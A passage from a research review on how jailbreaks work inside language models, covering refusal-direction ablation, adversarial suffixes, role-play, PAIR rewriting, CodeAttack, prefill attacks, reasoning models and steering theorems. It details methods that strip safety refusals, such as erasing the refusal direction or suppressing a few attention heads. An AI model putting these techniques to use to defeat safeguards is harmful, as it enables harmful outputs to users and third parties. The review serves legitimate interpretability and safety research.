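|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0.264 | 0.941 |
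| Jailbreak prompts | 0.489 | 0.963 |

The figures are average vulnerabilities across the twelve models. Ablation worked in all of them, raising vulnerability to plain harmful requests to between 0.799 and 0.982. As a control, the researchers erased a random direction in three of the models. This changed vulnerability to plain requests by at most 0.025, so the large effect depends on which direction is erased.

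Before ablation, the models refused about half the time despite the jailbreak, and ablation removed nearly all of those refusals. The two methods therefore overlap in one respect, since when a jailbreak prompt failed, the refusal still depended on the direction that ablation removes. The result is weaker evidence about the prompts that succeeded. They might have lowered the refusal signal far enough for the model to comply, or they might have worked in another way, and ablation would have the same result in either case.

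The figures are weakened a little because, in five of the twelve models, no candidate direction met all of Arditi's selection criteria. For those models, the researchers dropped the requirement that erasing the direction should barely change predictions on harmless requests. This makes side effects more likely, although erasing the direction still rarely produced incoherent replies.

The judge also misclassified many refusals as compliance. Its scores gave an average vulnerability to jailbreak prompts of 0.528 across the 150 models, which the researchers revised to 0.278 after checking a sample by hand. The true levels before ablation are therefore probably well below those in the table. But errors of this size could not explain a rise to 0.963 unless ablation also made the judge much less accurate.

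Chang and colleagues then tried to remove refusal from one model with a direction taken from another. This failed completely between separately pretrained models, because the two directions were almost at right angles. Nothing in training makes the same direction mean the same thing in two networks. They therefore ran both models on the same instructions and calculated the rotation that best aligned their activations. After rotation, the other model's direction raised vulnerability on average 90 per cent as much as the model's own direction did. The figure was 4 per cent when they calculated the rotation from mismatched instructions.

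This suggests that separately pretrained models have similar refusal mechanisms even though they are vulnerable to different jailbreaks. But the match may be weaker than it appears, because about half of the activations used to calculate the rotation came from template tokens, which are the same in every prompt. When the researchers left these tokens out, the rotation no longer aligned the directions well for one of the three base models. Closer alignment also did not reliably produce a larger effect. Chang and colleagues conclude that a rotated direction can remove refusal in another model, but they do not conclude that the two models share a direction.

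### Where the signal tracks vulnerability

Ablation removes the signal, but a jailbreak prompt leaves some of it in place, so Chang and colleagues also measured the signal on each jailbreak prompt in the unedited models. In all twelve models, prompts with a higher projection had lower vulnerability, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.78. Statistically, the projection accounts for 30 to 61 per cent of the variation in vulnerability across prompts, though some of that may reflect differences between the underlying requests.

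Comparing two models on the same prompts removes this problem. For separately pretrained models $A$ and $B$ with projections $p$ and vulnerabilities $v$, the researchers calculated

$$\text{link} = -\,r\,(p_A - p_B,\; v_A - v_B)$$

with a correction for noise. The link is positive when the model with the higher projection on a prompt is usually the one that resists it better. Before measuring it, they decided to treat a value of 0.5 or more as a sign that the differences in vulnerability run through the signal, and a value below 0.3 as a sign that they mostly arise elsewhere.

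The strength of the link depended on where they measured it. These models have 16 layers, numbered from 0 to 15. Across 72 pairs of models from the other 24 datasets, the link was 0.306 at the second-to-last token in layer 11, but 0.575 at the last token in layer 13. It was low at all the earlier template tokens, in every layer. The researchers chose layer 13 after exploring the original twelve models, but they registered that choice before collecting data from the others, so the higher value is not just the result of picking the best of many locations.

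Layer 13 is among the late layers that Arditi's method for choosing an ablation direction excludes. When Chang and colleagues instead used the layer and token they had chosen for ablation in each model, the link was only 0.102. Part of the reason may be that the chosen tokens differed from model to model. Even so, the direction whose erasure best removes refusal isn't necessarily the one that best tracks which jailbreaks succeed.

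The researchers tested whether the signal at layer 13 was simply an early view of the coming reply. They used the *logit lens*, which converts a middle layer's activation into next-token probabilities as if it were the model's final activation, to estimate how likely the model was to open with a refusal. This estimate had a correlation of only 0.349 with vulnerability. After the researchers controlled for it, the signal still had a correlation of 0.528 with vulnerability. The signal therefore contains information about refusal beyond the model's choice of first word.

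They also tried to repeat the analysis with a harm direction, computed at the last token of the instruction, as Zhao and colleagues had done. Its correlation with vulnerability was close to zero, always between -0.14 and 0.14. This doesn't show that jailbreaks are independent of how a model represents harm, because the direction mostly captured how a sentence ended rather than harm. Of the harmful instructions used to compute it, 84 per cent ended in a word, compared with 19 per cent of the harmless ones. In 71 of the 75 pretraining runs, the identity of the final token explained at least 97 per cent of the variation in the projections.

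Chang and colleagues therefore dropped the comparison. The same flaw could affect other harm directions computed at this position, depending on the instructions used. It probably does not explain the main result of Zhao and colleagues, because adding a direction that represented only punctuation should not make a model describe a harmless question as harmful.

### Raising and lowering the signal

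Chang and colleagues next changed the refusal signal while a model was answering jailbreak prompts. They added a multiple of the refusal direction at layer 13, at the last token of the prompt and at every token of the reply. They measured the amount added in standard deviations of the model's projections across prompts, so adding +1 raises the projection by about as much as it typically varies between prompts.

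In the one model tested this way, average vulnerability was 0.484 with no push, 0.741 with a push of −2 and 0.214 with a push of +2. It fell at each step from −2 to +2, so the signal's effect is more gradual than all-or-nothing. On this evidence, a jailbreak prompt that lowers the signal only partway should still make the model more likely to comply.

Even the largest downward push left about a quarter of the replies as refusals, far more than ablation left on average across the twelve models. Several differences between the two edits could explain this. Ablation acts on every layer and every token, whereas the push begins late in the network and leaves the request tokens unchanged. The suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied also leaves those tokens unchanged.

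Adding the refusal signal can make a model refuse even harmless requests, so adding enough of it might restore refusal whatever had caused the model to comply. Restoring refusal this way therefore doesn't prove that the jailbreaks worked by lowering the signal. A stricter test would use values the signal takes naturally and predict which prompts should become more or less effective.

### Transplanting one model's signal into another

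Chang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on pairs of separately pretrained models. Call the model they edited $M$ and the other model $O$. For each jailbreak prompt, they recorded both models' projections at layer 13 and put them on a common scale, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations above or below that model's own average. While $M$ answered the prompt, they added

$$\sigma_M\,(z_O - z_M)$$

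along $M$'s own refusal direction, where $\sigma_M$ is the standard deviation of $M$'s projections. Suppose a prompt has a value of 0.5 in $M$ and −0.3 in $O$. The edit then lowers $M$'s projection by 0.8 standard deviations, which should make $M$ more likely to comply. On a prompt where $O$ has the higher value, the edit raises the projection instead. These changes average out to zero, so the edit should alter which prompts work on $M$ and leave the overall rate about the same. In the first three pairs, the average vulnerability moved by at most 0.008.

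If the signal accounts for the differences between the two models, the edited model $M'$ should be vulnerable to the same prompts as $O$. The researchers measured how far this happened with a quantity they call *closure*:

$$\text{closure} = \frac{r(M', O) - r(M, O)}{r(M, M_{\text{twin}}) - r(M, O)}$$

Each $r$ is a correlation between two vulnerability profiles. The numerator is how much the edit increases $M$'s similarity to $O$. The denominator is the similarity between $M$ and its twin minus the original similarity between $M$ and $O$, which is the largest gain one could reasonably expect. Closure is 0 if the edit doesn't change $M$'s similarity to $O$, and 1 if it makes $M$ as similar to $O$ as $M$ is to its twin.

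In the first three pairs, the correlation between $M$ and $O$ was about 0.82 before the edit and 0.90 after it, and the correlation between twins was about 0.984. These rounded figures give a closure of 0.08/0.164, or about 0.49; the exact average was 0.483. The researchers also ran several controls on the same pairs.

| Values given to $M$ | Closure |
|---|---|
| $O$'s value for the same prompt | 0.483 |
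| The value from $O$'s twin for the same prompt | 0.498 |
| $O$'s values, assigned to the wrong prompts | −1.229 |
| $O$'s values at layer 11, second-to-last token | 0.029 |
| No change | −0.020 |

The most important control, the one with the wrong prompts, applied the same values but shuffled them, so that the change to each prompt was unrelated to that prompt. Closure is negative when an edit makes $M$ less like $O$ than it was before. With the rounded figures above, a closure of −1.229 means that the correlation fell from 0.82 to about 0.62. The gain in similarity therefore depended on giving each prompt the right value, and disturbing the model by a similar amount did not produce it.

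Values from $O$'s twin worked as well as values from $O$. Models from the same pretraining run therefore share the signal that produces the effect, and this signal doesn't depend on the order of the safety training.

The transplant at layer 11 had almost no effect on average, although the three pairs varied too much for that average to mean much. By contrast, ablating the direction from that same layer and token at least doubled vulnerability to plain harmful requests in ten of the twelve models. A direction can thus be necessary for refusal while its ordinary variation from prompt to prompt has little to do with which jailbreaks succeed.

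Chang and colleagues predicted that more pairs would give similar results, and nine more had an average closure of 0.495. The average across all twelve pairs was 0.492, and individual pairs ranged from 0.395 to 0.622.

### The half that remains

The signal therefore accounts for about half of the difference between separately pretrained models in which jailbreak prompts work on them, but this does not mean it explains half of all successful jailbreaks. Before the edit, $M$'s profile already accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in $O$'s profile (0.82 squared). The transplant raised this to about 81 per cent, and a twin would reach 97. The 67 per cent reflects what the models have in common, such as templates that work on both and requests that both usually refuse. Transplanting differences between models cannot show whether this common part also depends on the refusal signal.

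Some of the remaining half may come from the method. One number per prompt is a crude way to transfer a signal, and the same value may not mean quite the same thing in two networks, so a better translation might close more of the gap. The half already explained may also be an overestimate, because the edit continues throughout the reply and so may have a stronger effect than the same difference at the end of the prompt alone.

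The rest could come from differences in how the models refuse, perhaps along additional refusal directions like those Wollschläger and colleagues found in larger models. Differences in how the models represent harm could also contribute, but this remains untested because the harm direction failed. All the transplant results come from models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on one dataset, so the share could be quite different in a larger model or after other safety training.

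A more direct test would be to take a jailbreak prompt that succeeds, raise its projection to the level that the same request produces without the jailbreak, and check whether the model refuses again. Arditi and colleagues measured both levels but did not raise the lower one to match the higher. Chang and colleagues changed the signal, but they either changed it by the same amount on every prompt or set it to match another model. Their prompts would suit such a test because 1,212 of them combine one of 300 known requests with one of 91 templates, so each of those requests can also be run without its template.

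## Jailbreaks that take another route

A jailbreak prompt can work without acting directly on the refusal signal. If a model refuses because it represents a request as harmful, a prompt that disguises the harm could prevent the refusal signal from arising. An attack could also leave both the harm and refusal signals in place and overcome them once the reply has begun. Researchers have found examples of each, although their measurements are not always comparable.

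### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Harm and refusal usually occur together, so Zhao and colleagues studied the exceptions in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: harmful requests that a model answered, and harmless ones that it refused. At each layer, they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests ($\mu_{\text{refused}}$) and of answered harmless requests ($\mu_{\text{answered}}$). They then scored each exception by which average it resembled more:

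$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered}})$$

A positive score means that the activation $h$ is closer to the refused harmful requests.

The scores depended on which token they were measured at. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered mostly had positive scores, and harmless requests that it refused mostly had negative ones, so activations there grouped by harm regardless of whether the model refused. At the last template token, just before the reply, the signs were reversed, so activations grouped by refusal. In Llama-2, this second pattern appeared only in the later layers.

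The directions from the two positions are also nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2. Adding either one can cause refusals, but the refusal direction causes more. In Llama-3 8B, the harmfulness direction at its best layer made the model refuse 94 per cent of harmless instructions, compared with 100 per cent for the refusal direction. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction, so a stronger harm signal evidently doesn't always lead to a refusal.

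Zhao and colleagues also asked Qwen2 whether harmful requests could cause harm. The unmodified model answered yes. Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to no, but subtracting the refusal direction left it at yes. The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence, because subtracting that direction would favour a yes anyway. Still, it suggests that a model can lose its tendency to refuse while keeping its representation of harm.

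The same is probably true of ablation. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, erasing one from a vector that points along the other leaves more than 99 per cent of that vector's length. This geometric estimate covers only one layer, whereas ablation acts on every layer and may change how later ones compute harm.

To see what jailbreak prompts do, the researchers averaged the score at the instruction's last token over all layers. They used its sign to classify prompts as harmful or harmless, so their accuracy on successful jailbreaks is also the share of those prompts that the model still represented as harmful:

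| Jailbreak | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Fixed template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Suffixes and templates generally lowered the refusal score but left the harmfulness score positive, except for templates in Qwen2. Persuasion prompts more often made the harmfulness score negative. Some of these results could be artefacts, because a suffix changes the last token of the instruction, and Chang and colleagues found that a harm direction may track little besides that token.

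These results also affect how to interpret the drop in the refusal signal that Arditi and colleagues measured when a suffix was added to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues point out that jailbreak prompts may resemble harmless prompts at the last template token simply because the model is about to answer both, so the resemblance does not show that the model represents jailbreak prompts as harmless.

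### Whether jailbreaks suppress harmfulness

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They tested 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests in four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. To find a harmfulness direction, they compared harmful questions with harmless rewrites that kept most of the words. They then measured how strongly the models expressed this direction at the end of each prompt.

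Most of the effective jailbreaks lowered the reading substantially, though much less in one of the four models. But the size of the drop did not match the success rate. The prompts that caused the largest drops, which place the harmful request among innocent writing tasks, were not the most successful. In Qwen1.5 14B, a role-play prompt that succeeded on 96.88 per cent of requests caused only a modest drop.

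The disagreement with Zhao and colleagues is partly about terminology. Ball and colleagues took their harmfulness direction from activations at the tag that marks the end of the instruction. That tag is part of the template, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses. The two harmfulness directions therefore probably measure different things, and Ball's may be closer to Zhao's refusal direction. If so, both groups found that jailbreak prompts lower a signal tied to refusal.

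Some disagreement may remain. Ball and colleagues knew that the end-of-instruction tag might encode refusal, so they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens in the question. The drop was smaller in three of the four models but did not disappear. They also tested many jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues did not, and some of those may well weaken the representation of harm.

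### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Ball and colleagues also found some of the best evidence that different jailbreaks have something in common. For each type of jailbreak, they computed a *jailbreak vector*, the average change in activation when that jailbreak is added to a request. Vectors from different types mostly had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, even when one type was gibberish and the other was ordinary English.

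A vector from one type of jailbreak also worked against other types. The researchers subtracted one type's vector while the model answered prompts of every type, all of which had previously succeeded. The average success rate fell from 100 per cent to below 14 per cent for every vector in every model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered it to between 57 and 71 per cent. When the researchers added a jailbreak vector while the models answered plain harmful requests, the models complied with 27 to 93 per cent of them, compared with 0 to 19 per cent for a random vector.

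In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) also found a common pattern, using a different method. They trained classifiers to tell safe prompts from harmful ones by the activations they produce, then applied the classifiers to seven kinds of jailbreak in five models. The activations of the jailbreak prompts moved towards those of the safe group. The jailbreaks also strengthened the components that promote words of agreement and weakened those that promote words of refusal.

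Both results fit a single mechanism, but they would also fit several mechanisms that lead to the same state. Every successful jailbreak leaves the model about to answer, and that state probably has a common internal signature however the model reached it. Subtracting the signature could then restore refusal even if one prompt had hidden the harm and another had weakened the link from harm to refusal. Classifiers trained on safe and harmful prompts have a similar limitation, because models usually answer the safe prompts and refuse the harmful ones.

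Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked more closely at what successful attacks leave in place. They traced the refusal direction back to individual attention heads in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using pairs of requests in which the model refused the plain version and answered the jailbroken one. About 10,000 attack attempts produced only 378 such pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

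When an attack succeeded, some attention heads in the early layers contributed much less to the refusal signal, a drop the researchers traced to the tokens the attack had added. Other heads, mostly in the middle layers, contributed at least as much as before. The attacks therefore weakened the signal only in some places, whereas ablation removes it everywhere.

The researchers then suppressed eight of the early heads while the models read plain harmful requests, and the success rate rose from zero to over 95 per cent. Weakening a few heads is therefore enough to cause compliance, although Yin, Han and Li accept that real attacks may also use other routes. They pooled several attack methods, including suffixes, many-example prompts and PAIR, so their averages could hide differences between types of attack.

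### Role-play, rewriting and code

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured three families of jailbreaks separately. They computed harmfulness and refusal directions at the same two tokens as Zhao and colleagues. In Llama-3.1 8B, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and differed most in the late layers, so they compared attacks at layer 27. They included only jailbreak prompts that had succeeded.

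The attacks were DAN, a role-play prompt that assigns the model an unrestricted persona; PAIR, the automated rewriting method; and CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task. Each had a different effect on the two signals:

- DAN lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal high.
- PAIR lowered the harmfulness signal and left the refusal signal active.
- CodeAttack lowered both, so that its prompts resembled harmless ones.

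The results for DAN and PAIR agree with Zhao's on harmfulness. Attacks that wrap a request in other text mostly leave the harm signal unchanged, and attacks that reword the request often lower it. A lower signal does not always mean that the prompt has misled the model, because rewording can make a request milder or vaguer. The lower signal would then be accurate, and the model would be answering a somewhat different question.

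PAIR's effect on refusal is harder to explain, because the model answered these prompts while its refusal signal was active. If that signal were enough to cause refusal, the model should have refused. *HARC* does not explain this, and it lists among its findings that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, which its own PAIR result contradicts.

The choice of layer may explain this. Layer 27 of 32 falls in the last fifth of the network, which Arditi's procedure excludes when choosing a direction to erase. A direction from there may reflect features of refused prompts without controlling refusal. The researchers report that the patterns hold at other layers where the two directions are distinct, but they did not test whether raising or lowering either signal during a jailbreak changes the outcome.

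Chua and colleagues also measured both signals during the reply, averaging over its first 32 tokens. They found a harmfulness direction for replies by comparing harmful replies with benign ones, and a refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful replies. They obtained the harmful replies by ablating the model's refusal direction.

Replies to DAN and PAIR prompts expressed both directions strongly. Replies to CodeAttack prompts expressed them less strongly, but still more than benign replies. The researchers conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it. This motivated their training method, which makes the two signals rise together. A simpler explanation is that any text on a harmful subject expresses the harmfulness direction for replies. Replies to successful jailbreaks would then always express it strongly, whether or not the model represents the text as something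 to refuse.

### Prefill attacks

A prefill attack cannot change any activation in the prompt, because the prefilled words come after it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) uses this property to study how a model can comply when the signals before the reply are intact. The paper is a single-author preprint, and most of its experiments use models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters.

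On 100 harmful requests to Qwen2.5 1.5B, a short opening phrase of agreement lowered the refusal rate from 1.00 to 0.03. Kwon had trained a probe to separate harmful requests from benign ones at the last token of the prompt. The harmful requests that the model now answered had an average score of 0.975 on this probe, and benign requests averaged 0.055. The attack also worked on larger models, but less completely. It lowered the refusal rate from 0.98 to 0.24 in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 1.00 to 0.15 in a 14-billion-parameter model.

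Kwon detected refusals by matching stock phrases, a method that can count an evasive reply as compliance. Such errors seem to have been rare. In a sample of 50 replies from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 48 were not refusals, and 45 of those contained substantive harmful content.

Kwon treats the probe as a measure of harm, but it may also measure refusal. It reads the last token before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations cluster by whether the model refuses. Either way, the prefill does not change the probe's reading, which makes this attack different from both ablation and the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied.

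The harm signal still has some influence. With a weaker prefill, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the rest. The probe's scores predicted which requests it would refuse with accuracies of 0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A strong prefill leaves almost no refusals to predict.

### Restoring refusal during the reply

Kwon next added the harm direction to the model's activations during the reply. At one middle layer, this restored refusal on 48 per cent of the requests. Random directions of the same length restored refusal on 14 per cent on average, but individual ones ranged from 0 to 60 per cent. On requests not used to compute the direction, the harm direction restored refusal on 42 per cent and random directions on 13 per cent. Adding the harm direction also made the model refuse 12 per cent of benign requests.

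The random directions are an important control because almost any disturbance can interrupt the text that a prefill has started. Kwon also replaced the whole activation at the start of the reply with an average taken from harmful prompts, and refusal returned in every case. An average taken from benign prompts had the same effect, so that experiment is not evidence about harm, and part of the 48 per cent must also come from disturbance.

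Where the edit was applied made a large difference. Kwon considered a stretch of text that began with the prefilled words and ended 18 tokens into the model's own continuation:

| Tokens that received the harm direction | Refusal restored |
|---|---|
| Prefilled words and the onset of the model's own text | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole stretch | 41% |

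In a separate test, adding the direction to the model's own tokens but not to the prefilled words restored at most 3 per cent. The edit must therefore include the prefilled words, and it works better if it extends slightly beyond them.

A fuller edit restored refusal more often. Kwon averaged the model's activations early in its replies, once when it refused plain requests and once when it complied under the prefill, then added the difference between the two averages. Refusal returned on 74 per cent of new requests, compared with none for a random vector. In Phi-3-mini the figures were 69 and 2 per cent. However, this difference includes everything that distinguishes the text of a refusal from that of a compliant answer. Adding it may just make the model write a refusal, which would not show that the prefill had suppressed one.

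### What keeps the model complying

To find out how the prefill continues to influence the reply, Kwon blocked the early tokens of the reply from attending to the prefilled words. The refusal rate rose from 3 to 24 per cent, and the share of replies with harmful content fell from 51 to 18 per cent. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, or blocking later tokens of the reply from attending to the prefill, had almost no effect.

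Kwon then repeated the experiment on the corresponding base model, which has had no safety training. The share of its replies with harmful content fell from 64 to 25 per cent, while with the control it stayed at 64. In a base model with 7 billion parameters, the share fell from 68 to 30 per cent, and to 66 with the control. Base models have no trained refusal for a prefill to switch off, so their dependence on the prefilled words is better explained by language models' ordinary tendency to continue the text they are given.

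Chat training seems to determine what happens when that dependence is broken. The chat model often starts to refuse, while the base model produces a worse continuation. When Kwon blocked attention to the prefill, the chat model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability towards refusal words as the base model did. Refusal training therefore has an effect here, but the prefill works mainly through a process that the base model also has.

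The evidence for this account is incomplete. Even with attention blocked, most of the chat model's replies were not refusals, so other pathways must contribute. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, blocking attention reduced harmful content, but the return of refusals did not clearly replicate. The full set of experiments covers only Qwen2.5 1.5B and Phi-3-mini.

In Kwon's study, the projection onto the harm direction at the start of the reply was 2.80 without the attack and 0.22 with it, a fall much like the one a suffix causes. But a control that forced the reply to begin with an unrelated, harmless phrase lowered the projection further, to −0.82. The projection therefore depended heavily on which words occupied that position. The readings that Chua and colleagues took during replies could have the same problem.

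### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they reply, so refusal can fail at more points. Some comply with harmful requests without any jailbreak. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it throughout the chain of thought.

In models with weak safety training, including several trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the probe's score rose early and stayed high during the reasoning, then fell sharply at the fixed tokens that close the chain of thought. Models with stronger safety training showed little or no drop. The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, and disabling about 3 per cent of heads reduced attack success rates to below 10 per cent. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

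This resembles a prefill attack in that the model complies even though the probe gives earlier tokens a high score. But the probe was trained on harmful requests that the model refused and ordinary requests that it answered, so a high score in the middle of the reasoning could mean that the model represents the request as harmful, not that it was going to refuse.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, avoided this problem by studying the models' replies instead of a probe. For each of 1,946 requests, they had four open models write five chains of thought, then five replies to each chain. Whether a reply was a refusal was much more consistent within a chain than across chains. For many requests, the model's state at the end of the prompt therefore did not determine whether it would refuse.

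The researchers next took requests whose outcome depended strongly on the chain of thought, and regenerated the rest of the text after each sentence of that chain. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS 20B, whose training included explicit reasoning about safety rules, the outcome emerged more gradually.

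Both studies included the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but they seem to place its decision at opposite ends of the chain of thought. The difference may arise because Yamaguchi and colleagues chose unusually unpredictable requests for the sentence-by-sentence test. It may also arise because the probe mainly tracks harm, in which case its score could stay high long after the opening sentence has made compliance likely.

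Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation, too, is less reliable in these reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. It increased compliance in all four, but typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent. A measurement at the end of the prompt may therefore miss much of what determines refusal in a reasoning model, whether the attacker edits activations or writes a prompt.

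### Signals changed by each attack

The table below compares ablation with the main attack families in ordinary chat models. The harm signal is measured at the end of the request, and the refusal signal just before the reply. Except for ablation and prefill, the entries describe changes that accompany successful attacks but may not cause their success.

| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal | During the reply | Source |
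|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | Probably mostly intact | Zero | Refusal signal stays at zero | Arditi and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues |
| Adversarial suffix | Mostly intact | Falls | Unclear | Arditi and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues |
| Role-play and fixed templates | Mostly intact, but mixed in Qwen2 | Falls | Both signals high (DAN) | Zhao and colleagues; Chua and colleagues |
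| Persuasion | Often falls | Unclear | Unclear | Zhao and colleagues |
| Iterative rewriting (PAIR) | Falls | Stays active | Both signals high | Chua and colleagues |
| Code disguise (CodeAttack) | Falls | Falls | Both signals moderate | Chua and colleagues |
| Prefill | Identical | Identical | Model continues from the words of agreement | Kwon |

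## Whether any prompt can reproduce the altered internal state

A jailbreak prompt and an edit can have the same effect on the harm and refusal signals but leave the residual stream different in thousands of other dimensions. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that almost surely no prompt can put an unedited model into the state that steering produces. The title refers to the function that turns prompts into activations, which would be *surjective* if its outputs covered the whole space of possible activations.

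### Why prompts miss almost every state

A model can receive only finitely many prompts, so the activations they produce at a given layer and token are separate points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues call the regions between these points *holes*.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that any two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at their last tokens. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random initial weights. The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the weights. In common transformer designs this function is *real-analytic*, meaning that around every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw has probability zero of hitting, just as $x^2 - 4$ is zero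 only at 2 and −2. So finding one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activations is enough to prove the result. The paper also proves that the result still holds after a finite number of ordinary training steps.

Steering adds a vector to the activations a prompt produces. Mishra's first theorem shows that if this vector is drawn at random from a continuous range, there is no chance that the resulting activations will exactly match those of any prompt. Similarly, if activations were points on a line and prompts could reach only the whole numbers, a random shift from a continuous range would have no chance of moving one whole number exactly onto another.

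Real steering vectors are not random, because researchers compute them from the model's own activations. On the line, the difference between two whole numbers is itself a whole number, so a shift of that size can lead from one prompt's point to another's. Likewise, if a refusal direction came from just one harmful and one harmless prompt, subtracting it would move the harmful prompt's activation exactly onto the harmless one's. The second theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each group. For an edited prompt and a candidate match, it considers

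$$g(\Theta) = \big\lVert x'(\Theta) - \big(x(\Theta) + \lambda v(\Theta)\big) \big\rVert^2$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ is the first prompt's activation just before the edit, $v$ is the steering vector, $\lambda$ is its strength and $x'$ is the candidate's activation. The two match only if $g$ is zero. A difference of means is itself an analytic function of the weights, so the earlier argument applies once Mishra and colleagues have constructed weights for which $g$ is not zero. Each candidate then has probability zero of matching, and finitely many zeros still add up to zero.

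Their third theorem covers a vector chosen to make the altered activation match one produced by a prompt at a single token. The two activations almost surely differ again at the next token, because matching them there would take a different vector.

The proof assumes that no position holds the same token in every harmful prompt, and likewise for the harmless prompts. Prompts to chat models don't meet this assumption, because a chat template gives them all the same first and last tokens. This probably doesn't undermine the result. The proof uses the assumption to exclude cases such as harmful prompts that all end in one token and harmless prompts that all end in another, and a shared template excludes that case too.

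### Whether the theorems cover ablation

The theorems concern a fixed vector added at every token, which includes subtracting the refusal direction ($\lambda = -1$). As Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *One Token Can Be Enough*, ablation can also be written as adding a multiple of that direction, but the multiple depends on the activation. The theorems as stated therefore do not cover ablation, though a similar conclusion probably holds. A prompt could match an ablated activation only if the activation it produces had a projection of exactly zero onto the refusal direction. By the same reasoning about analytic functions, that should almost never happen, but Mishra and colleagues do not prove it.

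Ablation sets the projection onto the refusal direction to exactly zero. According to Arditi, most harmless prompts already have a projection of about zero. The small difference rules out an exact match, but it is unlikely to affect the model's reply.

### Two searches for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small chat models, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They subtracted the refusal direction on ten harmful requests and added an "evil" persona vector on ten other questions.

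The first search used SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that reconstructs a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompt from unedited activations in every model, with the correct token's activation at a distance of about zero from the target. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every prompt and model, because even the closest token's activation was far from the target.

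A prompt's failure to reproduce the steered activation at the first token is weak evidence about jailbreaks. The first token can attend only to itself, so an unedited model has only one possible activation there for each token in the vocabulary. In a chat model, the first token is also a template marker that comes before the user's text, so no user's prompt can change its activation, although steering every position does.

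The researchers then forced SipIt to pick the nearest token at each position. This mostly gave back the original prompt, which the model refused as usual. Increasing the steering strength did not bring other tokens closer. They take this as a sign that steering moves activations in ways no other prompt can reproduce. But SipIt searches only prompts of the same length as the original and fixes each token before trying the next, so it would miss a jailbreak that wraps the request in a long story.

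In the second search, which allowed longer prompts, the researchers put between 1 and 64 examples before each request. Each example paired a harmful request with the steered model's answer. They then measured the distance between the activations on the request and reply and the steered model's activations on the same text. In Llama, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, even though 32 or 64 examples began to get past refusal. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly. Mishra and colleagues conclude that many-example jailbreaks and steering produce similar results in different ways.

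The measure they used makes this result hard to interpret. They read activations at the layer where they add the vector, so with no examples the distance equals the vector's length. Suppose that length is 5, and that a set of examples lowers the projection onto the refusal direction by exactly 5 while changing the rest of the activation by 12. The distance grows from 5 to 12, even though the projection now matches exactly. A long prefix can change an activation in many ways unrelated to refusal, and the distance includes all of them.

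They also counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In one of their samples with 64 examples, the model answered a request for a hacking program by describing a social media campaign for network security. Some of the "successful" prompts may therefore have confused the model without reproducing the steered model's output.

In a smaller but more telling test, the researchers put the steered reply into the prompt and told Llama to copy it. The model did so word for word, but its activations at those words still differed from those in the steered run. The same text can therefore come from different internal states, although here the model was only copying the reply, not composing it.

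### Exact matches and near matches

The lack of an exact match between prompted and steered activations cannot by itself show that prompting and steering differ in any important way. By Nikolaou's result, adding a full stop to a jailbreak prompt almost surely changes the activation at its last token, but nobody would conclude from this that the prompts with and without the full stop work in different ways.

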